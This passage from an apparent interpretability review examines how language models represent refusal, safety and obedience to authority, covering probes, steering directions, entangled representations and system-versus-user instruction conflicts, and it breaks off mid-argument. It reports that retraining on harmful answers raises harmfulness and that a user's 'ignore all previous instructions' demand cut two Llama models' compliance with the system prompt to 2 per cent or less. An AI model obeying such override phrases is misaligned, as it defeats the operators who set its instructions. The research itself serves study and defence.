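The probes transferred better in one direction than the other, a difference the cosine can't show. Probes trained to recognise safety refusals were 0.80 to 0.86 accurate on knowledge refusals, about the same as on safety refusals. Probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 0.58 to 0.63 accurate on safety refusals, probably because they relied on signs of an unfamiliar name, which don't help in recognising a harmful request about something real.

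In Son and colleagues' account of refusal, the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. The part specific to knowledge refusals became strong only in the last layers. When they translated directions in those layers into words, the common direction promoted words such as "sorry" and suppressed "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

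This account is incomplete, because the network has to detect that a name is fictional or a request harmful before it can commit to refusing. The late signals may concern how it words the reason, which it has already detected. In a fuller account, several detectors would lead to a common decision, followed by specific explanations.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) adds ambiguity as a third reason for not answering a question. For instance, someone might ask when the film *Casino Royale* came out without saying which film of that name they mean. The researchers calculated a direction for each reason from 64 pairs of questions that differed only in the words that made the question unanswerable, ambiguous or harmful.

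Adding any of these directions in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B could make the model decline questions it would otherwise have answered. Steering along the direction for one reason also affected abstention for the other reasons, which Itai and colleagues take as evidence that the directions share a component. Directions from closely matched pairs worked better than those from unrelated sets of questions. Loose matching may therefore be one reason Joad and colleagues found lower similarities than Son and colleagues did.

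### How many directions refusal needs

If refusals share one component, a single direction might be enough to control them all. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that control it reliably, after which adding more helps little. The study used two small models, Llama 3.1 (eight billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (three billion).

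A single direction was enough to steer refusals of harmful requests. But different methods of calculating it gave distinct directions that worked about equally well, at least in Qwen, so successful steering doesn't identify a unique place where the network stores refusal.

Wang and colleagues also studied refusals that had nothing to do with safety. The model declined even a harmless question about nuclear physics because it had been instructed to refuse every request. Five directions were not enough to control these refusals reliably. They were the only refusals in this group of studies that were themselves a form of obedience, since the model was following an instruction, and they were also the hardest to control with a few directions.

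Part of the difference may come from the method. Wang and colleagues calculated the safety directions from prompts alone, but the general ones from prompts followed by complete answers that either refused or complied. Including the answers may capture more about how refusals are worded. Using five directions failed, and adding more might not help, because the relevant information may not lie along fixed directions.

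### One mechanism or many with a common exit

Several of these results conflict less than they seem to. Rocchetti and Ferrara found little sharing between tasks in the information probes use to judge a text, whereas Sun and colleagues found a common template in the components that produce text. Joad and colleagues showed that many different directions can bring about a refusal, while Wang and colleagues asked the stricter question of whether a few directions give full control over refusal.

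Two disagreements are more substantial. The first is about planning, where the flaw in Rocchetti and Ferrara's timing test makes the position of Stolfo and others more plausible. The second is about where in the network refusals for different reasons diverge. Joad and colleagues found distinct directions around the middle of Gemma 2, while Son and colleagues place the specialisation mainly in the last layers of the models they studied, which include Gemma 2. Son and colleagues' own figures suggest a compromise, since the directions for the two kinds of refusal already differed noticeably at the layer where they were most similar.

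Nearly all the evidence for a shared component in refusal is compatible with many separate mechanisms that act through the same later part of the network. Most refusals begin with an apology or a statement that the model can't help. Separate mechanisms for detecting harm, ambiguity and missing knowledge could all feed into the part that produces these openings. Steering that part would cause refusals of every kind, whether or not the decisions behind them had anything in common.

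Unlike refusal, compliance has no common output. Writing in capitals and avoiding commas produce different texts, so there is less reason to expect them to share a final stage of processing. The unity that researchers find in refusal may therefore be weak evidence about obedience in general. Finding a shared component behind very different acts of compliance would be stronger evidence for a general mechanism than anything in the refusal studies.

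Researchers could test whether a model has a general mechanism for complying by transferring compliance from one instruction to another. Models sometimes ignore an instruction, especially when a prompt contains many, so researchers could compare runs in which a model follows an instruction to write in capitals with runs in which it ignores it, and calculate the difference in activations at each layer. They could then add this difference to a run in which the model is ignoring an instruction to avoid commas. If the model has a general mechanism for complying, it should now avoid commas. If each instruction has its own mechanism, the model should start writing in capitals or not change at all.

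The depth at which the transfer works would help distinguish the two accounts. If there is a single mechanism, the transfer should work from around the layer where the model has finished processing the instruction. If there are many mechanisms that converge, it should work only in later layers, after they have converged. The test would need many pairs of instructions, because two similar ones might share a mechanism that others don't use.

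The researcher would also need to control for the skill of writing in capitals. A model can write in capitals because it is continuing text that is already in capitals, and activations from such runs would show which part of the difference concerns capitals and which concerns following the instruction. Another control would put the same instruction in a passage that the model is only supposed to summarise. A component that responded equally to the direct instruction and the one in the passage would be reacting to the wording of a command, regardless of whether the model had been given one.

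## The view that such concepts are entangled with everything else

A more pessimistic view is that ordinary training doesn't keep even the habits that make up obedience separate from a network's other behaviour, so developers might be unable to adjust them individually. Making a model more willing to follow its manager might also change its tone, its honesty or its arithmetic. The evidence for this view comes from small networks that draw pictures, safety training, and artificial classification tasks, all of which are fairly distant proxies for obedience.

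### Fractured and entangled representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which is that networks trained by gradient descent (repeated small corrections) towards a single fixed objective may represent concepts in a fractured and entangled way. A representation is fractured if the network uses disconnected mechanisms for the same concept in different contexts when one would have been enough. It is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent affect one another. For example, changing the hair colour in an image generator also changes the foliage in the background. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each concept and no interference between them.

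A network could have either fault without the other. The bakery assistant's obedience is fractured into three separate habits, but he can change one without disturbing the others. If a model had a single general mechanism for complying that also made it flatter people, its obedience would be unified but entangled. Under the hypothesis, ordinary training tends to produce both faults.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the function y = |x|, which is equally steep on either side of zero, to study the consequences for training. The three networks below all compute this function, where ReLU(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise.

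- **Unified:** y = k × (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)), with k = 1
- **Fractured:** y = a × ReLU(x) + b × ReLU(−x), with a = 1 and b = 1
- **Entangled:** y = a × ReLU(x) + c × x, with a = 2 and c = −1

Suppose a developer wants both sides to have a steepness of 1.2 but has training examples only for positive x. In the first network, adjusting k brings both sides to 1.2. In the second, b has no effect when x is positive, so training changes only a, and the negative side keeps its steepness of 1. In the third, a and c affect the positive side equally, so gradient descent raises each by 0.1. The positive side reaches 1.2, but c rises to −0.9, which lowers the steepness of the negative side to 0.9.

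If positive numbers stood for orders in shops and negative numbers for orders in hospitals, all three networks would pass the same tests at first. Training them to obey better in shops would then improve obedience in hospitals in the unified network, leave it unchanged in the fractured one, and worsen it in the entangled one.

Lehman and Stanley compared symmetrical networks built by hand with networks trained from scratch. They repeatedly retrained both kinds on positive x, towards a new slope and back, and measured the error for negative x. The hand-built networks kept the original function much better, but gradient descent could break even these if the new slope was too far from the old one.

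### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues take their main evidence from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network produced each picture by converting each pixel's position into a colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked, and the site made new pictures by randomly altering the networks behind their choices. Over many generations, this produced recognisable skulls, butterflies and apples.

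These networks are unusually easy to inspect because each hidden neuron has an activity level for every pixel, so a researcher can draw its activity as a picture too. Kumar and colleagues took a network equivalent in architecture to the one that had evolved to draw a skull, gave it new random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two networks' skulls look identical.

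In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only in the output layer.

The researchers also varied single weights to see how the picture changed. One weight in the evolved network opened and closed the skull's mouth, and another made it wink. Varying weights in the trained network produced meaningless distortions, usually breaking the symmetry. The entanglement was clearer in the apple. One weight in the evolved network swung the stem from side to side and did nothing else. In the trained network, a weight that changed the apple's size also changed the stem, and one that changed the background also changed the stem's colour.

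Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning explains much of the difference. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything resembling a skull, so later features could build on it, whereas gradient descent moved directly towards the finished picture. They don't claim that gradient descent always causes the problem. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) have since trained more regular picture networks with gradient descent by adding a second network that rewards the first for easily compressible activations (*Are UFOs Real?*).

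One objection is that these networks are tiny and each draws only one picture. Any set of weights that gives the right pixels scores equally well, so training does little to favour a symmetrical mechanism. A language model is trained on instructions in millions of settings, and one shared mechanism might work better than a separate one for each. Kumar and colleagues accept that more examples could eventually unify a representation, but think that further examples might also produce more fracture along with better scores. They suggest training a network on two skulls, then four, then eight, to see which happens.

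### Looking along other axes

The network trained to produce the skull image might also have an orderly representation that looks disorderly because the researchers examined it one neuron at a time. In other small networks described earlier, rotating the coordinates revealed modules that were not visible in individual neurons. Kumar and colleagues tried one systematic rotation, principal component analysis, and found only slightly more order.

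Varying whole columns of weights in random directions is equivalent to varying a single weight after a random rotation. Doing so still changed the evolved skull in meaningful, symmetrical ways and still distorted the trained skull.

This is good evidence that the trained skull is fractured. Any mixture of symmetrical patterns is symmetrical, so if the network had drawn the skull from symmetrical features hidden by a rotation, the random changes should have preserved the symmetry. The result is weaker evidence of entanglement, because even in a network with perfectly separate features for the mouth, eyes and outline, a random direction would change all three at once. Only a search for the best rotation could rule out separate features.

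Concepts can also take forms that no rotation would reveal. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the strong claim that networks represent all their features as directions from the weak claim that they represent some of them this way. The survey lists counterexamples to the strong claim, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. One group of researchers found no linear representation of relations that are rare in the training text, such as which person runs which company. A linear search could miss authority if it is also stored non-linearly, but an unrestricted non-linear search can find structure even in an untrained network.

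### Signs of fracture in language models

Kumar and colleagues' evidence about large models is mostly behavioural. In all three trials of each question, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but gave ten as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. Kumar and colleagues infer that it used different mechanisms to add different kinds of object. GPT-4 answered both questions correctly, which could mean that it had learned either a unified mechanism or enough separate ones.

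In April 2025, GPT-4o could follow an instruction to replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a sequence and leave the others alone. When given the same instruction for the words in "I am coming for tomorrow that way", it also changed the second word, "am", to "are" or "were". Kumar and colleagues see this as a hint that following instructions is entangled with grammar.

The two tasks are less alike than they seem. In ordinary English only "I" goes with "am", so replacing the first word and keeping the second produces an ungrammatical sentence, whereas any sequence of numbers is acceptable. A model with one general mechanism for following instructions could make this mistake if a strong tendency to produce grammatical text outweighed the instruction. A conflict between these two tendencies would not mean that they are stored inseparably.

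A transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello seemed to track the board, but researchers found that it did so with many narrow rules. One rule applied only when a player had just moved to square A4 and squares B4 and C4 were occupied. This supports fracture in transformers, at least for a board game, but it doesn't show that changing one of these rules would disturb unrelated abilities. Kumar and colleagues present their claim about large models as a possibility that needs investigation.

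### Directions that affect both safety and usefulness

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for entanglement directly in five Llama and Qwen language models with about one to seven billion parameters. Their proxy was safety, meaning how far a model avoids giving harmful answers. They asked whether some subspace of the weights or activations holds safety without also holding the ability to do useful work.

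To find a candidate safety subspace in the weights, the researchers subtracted each model's weights before post-training from its weights afterwards. Since post-training teaches much besides safety, they also trained the pretrained models on safe answers alone and repeated the subtraction. They then used singular value decomposition to split each difference into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the change they accounted for, and took the top-ranked directions as the candidate subspace.

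They next retrained the models on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 harmful answers, and divided the resulting change in the weights into two parts:

part inside the subspace = P × change

part outside the subspace = (I − P) × change

Here P is the matrix that projects onto the subspace, and I is the identity matrix. If the subspace encoded only safety, the change from harmful training should lie mostly inside it, and the change from training on mathematics mostly outside it.

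Neither the change from training on mathematics nor the change from training on harmful answers lay mainly inside the subspace. The share inside grew steadily as the subspace included more directions, at about the same rate for both. However, the part inside the subspace affected behaviour more than a random part of the same size. Keeping it made models trained on mathematics better at mathematics and models trained on harmful answers more harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions make the model sensitive to training in general and are not specific to safety.

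In another experiment, researchers retrained the models on a mixture of 80 per cent mathematics and 20 per cent harmful answers. Removing the candidate safety directions from the resulting change in the models' weights reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability. It damaged mathematical ability more than removing random directions did, but reduced harmfulness no further.

They also give scores for models that kept only part of the change. The table below shows the results of keeping half the directions. Mathematics scores are percentages on GSM8K, and a language model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

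| Model and measure | Before retraining | Random half kept | Top-ranked half kept | Whole change kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, mathematics | 47 | 53 | 55 | 60 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.80 | 2.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, mathematics | 61 | 64 | 65 | 73 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, harmfulness | 1.47 | 1.62 | 1.69 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | 74 | 76 | 75 | 81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.46 | 1.60 | 1.96 |

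These figures don't quite support the claim that the directions affect safety and usefulness equally. Keeping the top-ranked half instead of a random half raised harmfulness in all three models, by 0.07 to 0.17, while mathematics scores changed by between −1 and 2 points. In each model, the difference in harmfulness was a larger share of retraining's total effect than the difference in mathematics was. The pattern varies with the number of directions, and the differences are small enough that repeated runs might change them, but a partial link between these directions and safety remains possible.

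Selecting half of all directions is also very coarse. In a weight matrix with 4,096 rows, that is 2,048 directions, and nobody who believes in a separable part expects that part to be so large. A few directions specific to safety could go unnoticed among hundreds that affect everything.

### What the comparisons can miss

Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for safety outside their candidate subspaces by comparing the main directions of the weight changes from different kinds of training. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. In the post-trained models, the changes from harmful training and from training on mathematics overlapped most. The researchers had expected the most overlap between the changes from post-training and from harmful training, since these affect safety in opposite ways.

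Both of those changes started from the same post-trained model, which might explain some of their similarity. That shared starting point doesn't explain why the changes from safety training and from mathematics overlapped most in the models trained only on safe answers. This overlap is better evidence that different kinds of training use the same parts of the weights.

However, a layer's weights determine both what it responds to and what it adds to the residual stream. In the usual arrangement of a weight matrix, multiplying by P on the left restricts only what the layer adds. Two behaviours could share output directions but respond to different inputs. This distinction is essential for obedience because the same words call for different responses depending on who said them.

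*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a way to use the input side. Let W be a weight matrix and K a collection of the layer's inputs during general reasoning tasks. The method restricts safety training to changes Δ for which ΔK = 0, so that:

(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

The layer then produces the same output as before for every input in K, whatever Δ does to other inputs. This guarantee covers only the tasks that supplied K. If the inputs for general tasks already fill the whole space, the only such change is zero, and the method can protect those tasks only approximately. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses a related method, which estimates the directions that matter for general ability from several small datasets. It recalculates them periodically because they can shift during training, so a separation that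 holds at the start may not hold at the end.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared 5,000 activations from each of three sets of prompts, one of mathematics problems and two of harmful material. The main directions for the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics. This is compatible with the finding that a single direction largely controls refusal, because activations for harmful and harmless prompts could vary in mostly the same ways and still differ along one direction that accounts for little of the variation. For example, if two long, parallel rows of dots sit one just above the other, the dots in each row vary along the same horizontal direction. The rows therefore overlap completely by this measure, even though height separates them perfectly.

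### Simple features can hide complex ones

A network may use very different amounts of its activity to represent two concepts that it computes equally well. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) demonstrated this with a small network that received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. The network had to report the value of one particular input and whether the number of 1s among four others was odd or even.

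The network learned both tasks perfectly, but Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature accounted for over half of the variation in activity in the layer just before the output, and the hard one for only about 5 per cent. Most neurons responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard feature usually responded more to the easy one. When the researchers reduced the activations to their two main directions, the network could still do the easy task but performed at chance on the hard one. Performance on the hard task improved only when they kept at least four directions.

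Networks represent easy features more strongly partly because they learn them first. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a complex feature can be computed in many ways, which can spread its activity over more dimensions. Transformers showed similar biases, but there were exceptions, including one type of image network that represented shape more strongly than colour even though it learned colour more easily.

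Obedience is probably a hard case, because recognising a legitimate order means combining its words with the speaker's identity and the limits of their authority. Tone and format are much simpler to recognise, so a direction that researchers find by comparing average activations could track courtesy more than obedience.

A rough calculation shows how easily this could happen. Suppose that courtesy accounts for ten times as much variation as obedience, roughly the ratio in the two-task network. The courtesy signal is then about 3.2 times as strong, because variation grows with the square of a signal's strength. If 70 per cent of the orders a model obeys are courteous, and 40 per cent of those it disobeys, the difference between the average activations contains:

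obedience: 1 × 1 = 1

courtesy: (0.7 − 0.4) × 3.2 = 0.96

The resulting direction would represent courtesy almost as much as obedience. Steering along it might make the model more polite, and a researcher could mistakenly conclude that the network stores obedience and courtesy together. Researchers could avoid this particular error by using equally courteous orders in both sets, but only if they had thought to control for courtesy.

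A model may also learn a simple correlate of obedience instead of obedience itself. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that if the input contains no information about authority and intent, training "can only learn a surface correlate". Developers usually mark which text comes from the system prompt and which from the user, so the input contains some of this information. But an email that a model reads while working may give no reliable sign of who wrote it.

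The bias towards simple features is better evidence that measurements can mislead than that concepts are entangled. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer on either task, without affecting the other, by adding or subtracting the direction for that feature. The hard feature needed a smaller change because it accounted for less of the activity. The two features could therefore be controlled separately, even though the easy one dominated almost every neuron. However, the researchers knew exactly which features to look for and had made them statistically independent in the training data, whereas obedience and courtesy are unlikely to be independent in ordinary text.

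### Whether sparse autoencoders undo the entanglement

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, agree that safety is entangled with other concepts in a model's ordinary activations. They claim that it becomes separable once a sparse autoencoder has rewritten those activations. Their method, SAILS, has three steps:

1. Run the model on safe and unsafe answers, and select the dictionary features whose average activity differs most between them.
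2. Collect the directions that those features stand for, and reduce them to a small set of perpendicular directions.
3. Use this set as the starting point for retraining the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them.

They compared SAILS with ordinary LoRA and with retraining every weight. The capability scores combine four tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

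| Model | Measure | Ordinary LoRA | Retraining every weight | SAILS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Safe answers | 87.6% | 89.2% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Capability | 0.362 | 0.321 | 0.366 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Safe answers | 92.4% | 92.2% | 99.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Capability | 0.350 | 0.313 | 0.404 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Safe answers | 92.0% | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Capability | 0.652 | 0.339 | 0.670 |

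SAILS had the best score on both measures for every model. This is evidence against the strictest version of entanglement, in which any gain in safety requires a proportional loss of usefulness. However, four tests can't detect every side effect.

The theoretical argument for SAILS is weaker. Wang and colleagues prove that the difference between two average activations recovers an r-dimensional safety subspace with an error of √(r − 1), which is 2 for five dimensions. The error arises because one difference gives only one direction, which can't span five dimensions however much data a researcher collects. But someone could obtain several directions without a sparse autoencoder by comparing several kinds of safe and unsafe answers.

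They also prove that their method's error can become arbitrarily small. The proof assumes that each concept has its own dictionary feature, that these features hardly interfere with one another, and that their directions closely match the true ones. It therefore assumes most of the separation it would need to demonstrate. Real sparse autoencoders may not meet these conditions, since separate training runs on the same model can produce very different features.

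A sparse autoencoder doesn't alter the network it describes. In the second version of the earlier two-neuron example, obedience lay along (0.8, 0.6) and politeness along (0, 1). An ideal sparse autoencoder would have separate features for these and would describe the activation (0.8, 0.6) as one unit of obedience and no politeness. Doubling the obedience feature would change the activation to (1.6, 1.2), which the autoencoder would describe as two units of obedience and still no politeness.

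Whether the model would also become more polite depends on how later layers use information about politeness. The sparse autoencoder's description is the same in either case. A clean list of features therefore shows that information about a concept can be separated, but whether the concept can be changed without affecting other behaviour depends on the rest of the network.

Wang and colleagues found that making their selected features 1.5 to 2.5 times as active reduced toxic output on harmful prompts by up to 32 per cent, and that suppressing them increased it. The features influence safety, but this measurement doesn't show what else they influence. The features' automatically generated labels include "Data privacy and user consent" and "Legal considerations and regulations". These sound more like topics of conversation than a disposition to refuse, and a lawyer's harmless question might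 also activate them.

The way training used the subspace also leaves its role unclear. When Wang and colleagues added a penalty for activity outside the safety subspace, the share of safe answers from the smaller Gemma model fell from 96.8 to 95.2 per cent. Safety might depend partly on directions outside the subspace, but the penalty could have done damage even if safety lay entirely inside, because it applied to the model's whole activation, including everything the model needed to understand the request. In the version that worked best, the subspace was only a starting point, and the researchers acknowledge that it changed during training. SAILS can improve safety more efficiently than ordinary retraining, but this does not show that the finished model keeps safety in a separate place.

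## Whether representing authority is the same as obeying it

The three views differ partly on what would count as storing obedience. A network could have the concept of authority without being disposed to obey, or do what an order requires without having the concept.

Experiments on language models have found something like both representing authority and obeying it. They use three proxies: moral judgements about authority, conflicts between system prompt and user instructions, and a trained ban on five ingredients.

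### Authority as a moral concern

Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory, divides morality into separate concerns called foundations. The usual list is care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and later versions add liberty. The authority foundation covers respect for legitimate leaders and traditions, and disapproval of people who defy them. A network that represents this foundation has some of the knowledge that obedience requires. If the pointer argument is right, training could make the network's goals refer to that knowledge.

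In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven pretrained models and their post-trained versions, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used about 200 short scenes for each of the five moral foundations and a similar set about social conventions. They found a direction for each foundation by subtracting average activations. They then measured how well each direction separated Reddit posts that people had labelled with that foundation from a comparison set.

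In the pretrained models, authority was the easiest foundation to separate from the comparison posts, with a median gap of 0.39 standard deviations, and loyalty was the hardest, with a median gap of 0.24. Even the larger gap is modest. By another measure, at the layer where the two sets were furthest apart, a post about authority would score higher than a comparison post about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

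Authority was much harder to tell apart from loyalty. The gap between the two was only 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations across all 14 models. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.07, compared with 0.82 between authority and sanctity. Yu and colleagues suggest that pretraining and post-training both reward compliance, which makes loyalty and authority overlap. But learning to predict text doesn't obviously reward compliance, and the overlap was already present in the pretrained models. A simpler explanation is that people often write about loyalty and authority together.

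In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) instead compared the angles between directions in three pretrained OLMo models, the smallest with about 1.5 billion parameters. The study included liberty as a sixth foundation. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to distinguish 32 moral sentences from neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic, and used the probe's weights as the direction.

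The six directions were distinct, but they had something in common. In the smallest model their average cosine similarity was about 0.22 at the first layer and 0.26 in the middle and late layers, where the directions were more reliable. Six unrelated concepts, including tense and grammaticality, had an average of only 0.013 when Reblitz-Richardson applied the same method to them. If every pair among k directions of length 1 has cosine similarity c, the average share of their squared length that lies along a single common axis is:

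common share = (1 + (k − 1)c) ÷ k

Six directions with a similarity of 0.26 give 2.3 ÷ 6, or about 38 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for six perpendicular directions. The common part may represent morality in general, but Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that it could also represent the emotional charge that moral sentences tend to have.

The study also reports that the six directions have an effective dimension of 5, meaning that it takes five perpendicular components to account for at least 90 per cent of the variation among them. Five is the maximum for six directions, because the calculation first subtracts their average. Six random directions would also score 5, so the figure shows only that the foundations have not merged into a single direction.

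In one control, Reblitz-Richardson compared the six non-moral concepts with a single shared pool of neutral sentences. The concepts' average similarity to one another rose to 0.53, close to that of the eleven kinds of refusal described earlier. This strengthens the suspicion that a shared pool of harmless prompts produced much of the similarity between refusals.

### What an authority direction represents

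In the smallest OLMo model, the probe for authority classified all 16 test sentences correctly at every layer. At layer 7, its direction was closest to the one for loyalty, with a cosine similarity of 0.33, and furthest from the one for care, at 0.19. The authority and loyalty directions are therefore far from identical, whereas Yu and colleagues found that the two concepts nearly merged. Both results can hold because Yu and colleagues measured how well a direction derived from tidy scenes sorts real posts. Many of those posts may touch on both concerns, which would make the concepts hard to separate even if their directions differ.

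The authority direction was almost as close to liberty, at 0.32, as to loyalty. Liberty concerns resistance to domination, so valuing it often conflicts with respecting authority. The similarity suggests that the direction partly tracks whether a sentence is about power and who has it, regardless of whether the sentence implies that people should defer, so a probe of this kind could respond equally to an obedient soldier and a mutinous one.

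It is also uncertain whether there is a single authority direction. Reblitz-Richardson recalculated the directions in a seven-billion-parameter model, using scenes that other researchers had written and tested on people. The new authority direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 with the original, the lowest of the six foundations. Much of this difference could be noise, since there were only five scenes per foundation, but anyone testing obedience with an authority direction still needs to specify which one they are using.

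Yu and colleagues tested whether their directions affect what a model says it values by adding each one while the model answered a standard questionnaire about the foundations. In the post-trained Llama model, authority was the hardest to influence. Its score rose by 0.041 points per unit of steering strength, compared with 0.239 for care. Steering with ten sparse autoencoder features that aligned with authority had a clearer effect, but steering this model with such features also lowered its score on a test of general knowledge by up to 3.45 percentage points. Yu and colleagues suggest that post-training partly buries signals related to compliance without erasing them. But care was also the easiest foundation to separate in this model, so authority may have moved less because its direction was poorer.

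Even a large effect on the questionnaire would not have shown obedience, because neither study gave a model an order to follow or defy.

Reblitz-Richardson came closer to studying a decision by using dilemmas. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more pain, which sets the moral foundation of care against that of authority. Probes learned to distinguish such dilemmas from neutral text. About 12 per cent of the squared length of the direction a probe learned for a dilemma lay in the plane of its two foundations, compared with 4 per cent for planes of foundations it did not involve. The two foundations contributed about equally, which Reblitz-Richardson takes as a sign that the model represents the tension between them and has not yet resolved it.

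The balance is weaker evidence than that, because the probes only had to tell dilemmas from neutral text. The two subjects could contribute equally whichever side the model would take. Much of the other 88 per cent may reflect style, since the dilemmas were short narratives and the neutral sentences were plain statements.

### When the system and the user disagree

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) directly tested which of two conflicting instructions a model obeys. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain English, using past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". They put one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, and then swapped them. A program checked which instruction the answer followed.

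All eight models followed either kind of instruction at least 94 per cent of the time when there was no conflict. When the two conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system's instructions ranged from 10 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 96 per cent. Even the weaker models could therefore understand the system's instructions and carry them out.

A model might favour the system's instruction merely because it comes first. To control for this, Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put both instructions in the user's message and measured how often the first one won. They subtracted this rate from the rate at which the model followed the system when the instructions came from different sources:

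effect of the system prompt = rate of following the system − rate of following the first of two user instructions

| Model | Effect of the system prompt |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.29 |

A model that could not distinguish the two sources should score about zero. Gemma 3 did, and its format has no separate place for a system prompt, so the system's text becomes part of the user's message. The two Llama models scored well below zero, which means they were less likely to follow an instruction when it moved from the user's message to the system prompt. They could not do this without distinguishing the sources, so their failure to follow the hierarchy probably has another cause.

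The models also responded differently to claims of authority. A statement that the system-level configuration took absolute priority raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance with the system by 27 percentage points but had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B. A user's demand to ignore all previous instructions reduced the two Llama models' compliance with the system to 2 per cent or less.

### Reading the outcome from the activations

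Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict which side would win, using activations at the last token before the answer. They compared three methods. One subtracts the average activation when the user wins from the average when the system wins. Another also corrects for the variation among prompts with the same outcome:

r = Σ⁻¹(mean when the system wins − mean when the user wins)

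Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activation's entries vary, separately and together. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to entries that vary little for other reasons. The third method, logistic regression, fits the weights to best predict the outcome.

At their best layers, these probes had balanced accuracies of 0.81, 0.97 and 0.92 respectively, where guessing would score 0.5. Much of this accuracy could come from detecting which conflict the model faced, since the model usually follows some instructions over others. A classifier scored 0.80 when given only the type of conflict, the style of each instruction and which way round the instructions were. The best probe beat this classifier by 17 points, while the simple difference of averages barely beat it.

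The 17-point lead may exaggerate how much the probe learned about the decision, because the comparison classifier scores each fact separately and adds the scores, so it cannot capture how the facts interact. Suppose a model prefers English to Spanish and plain text to JSON, whoever asks. In the "forward" order, the system asks for English in the first conflict and for JSON in the second. The model would do what the system asks in the first conflict but not in the second, so the conflict and the order together would predict every outcome. But the comparison classifier has to give "forward" the same score in both conflicts, even though that order has opposite effects in them. A classifier that could account for the interaction might score well above 0.80 without any access to the network.

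Other evidence suggests that the probes rely heavily on the particular conflict they were trained on. In two more models, Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on one category of conflict and tested them on others. Average accuracy was 0.50 in Qwen 2.5 and 0.56 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 within the same category. If these networks had one signal for "the system wins" across all conflicts, the probes should have transferred better.

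### Why reading and controlling come apart

The three methods found very different directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average cosine similarity between the difference of averages and the corrected version was 0.02, ignoring sign. The logistic regression direction had a similarity of 0.07 with the first and 0.30 with the second. Several nearly perpendicular directions can predict the same outcome, so a probe's direction doesn't show where the network stores its decision.

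Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered the model on four of the conflicts to see which directions control the decision. They excluded incoherent answers, because a program can count gibberish as compliance. With one direction, 98 per cent of the answers were repetition loops. The table shows how often the remaining answers followed the system. The figures for single conflicts come from a somewhat lower steering strength, at which the average of the four directions reached 0.395.

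| Direction added at layer 12 | Answers that followed the system |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| Corrected difference of averages, the best at separating outcomes | 0.156 |
| Logistic regression on one conflict | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Average of four such directions, one per conflict | 0.530 |

Shifting the model's activations along the direction that best separated the outcomes hardly changed those outcomes. This can happen because a probe is trained to find whatever predicts the outcome most reliably, whether or not later layers use it. If later layers don't use it, changing it has little effect on what the model does.

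Suppose an activation contains two numbers that each depend on which side will win. Later layers use the first and ignore the second, which varies only slightly but tracks the decision with very little noise.

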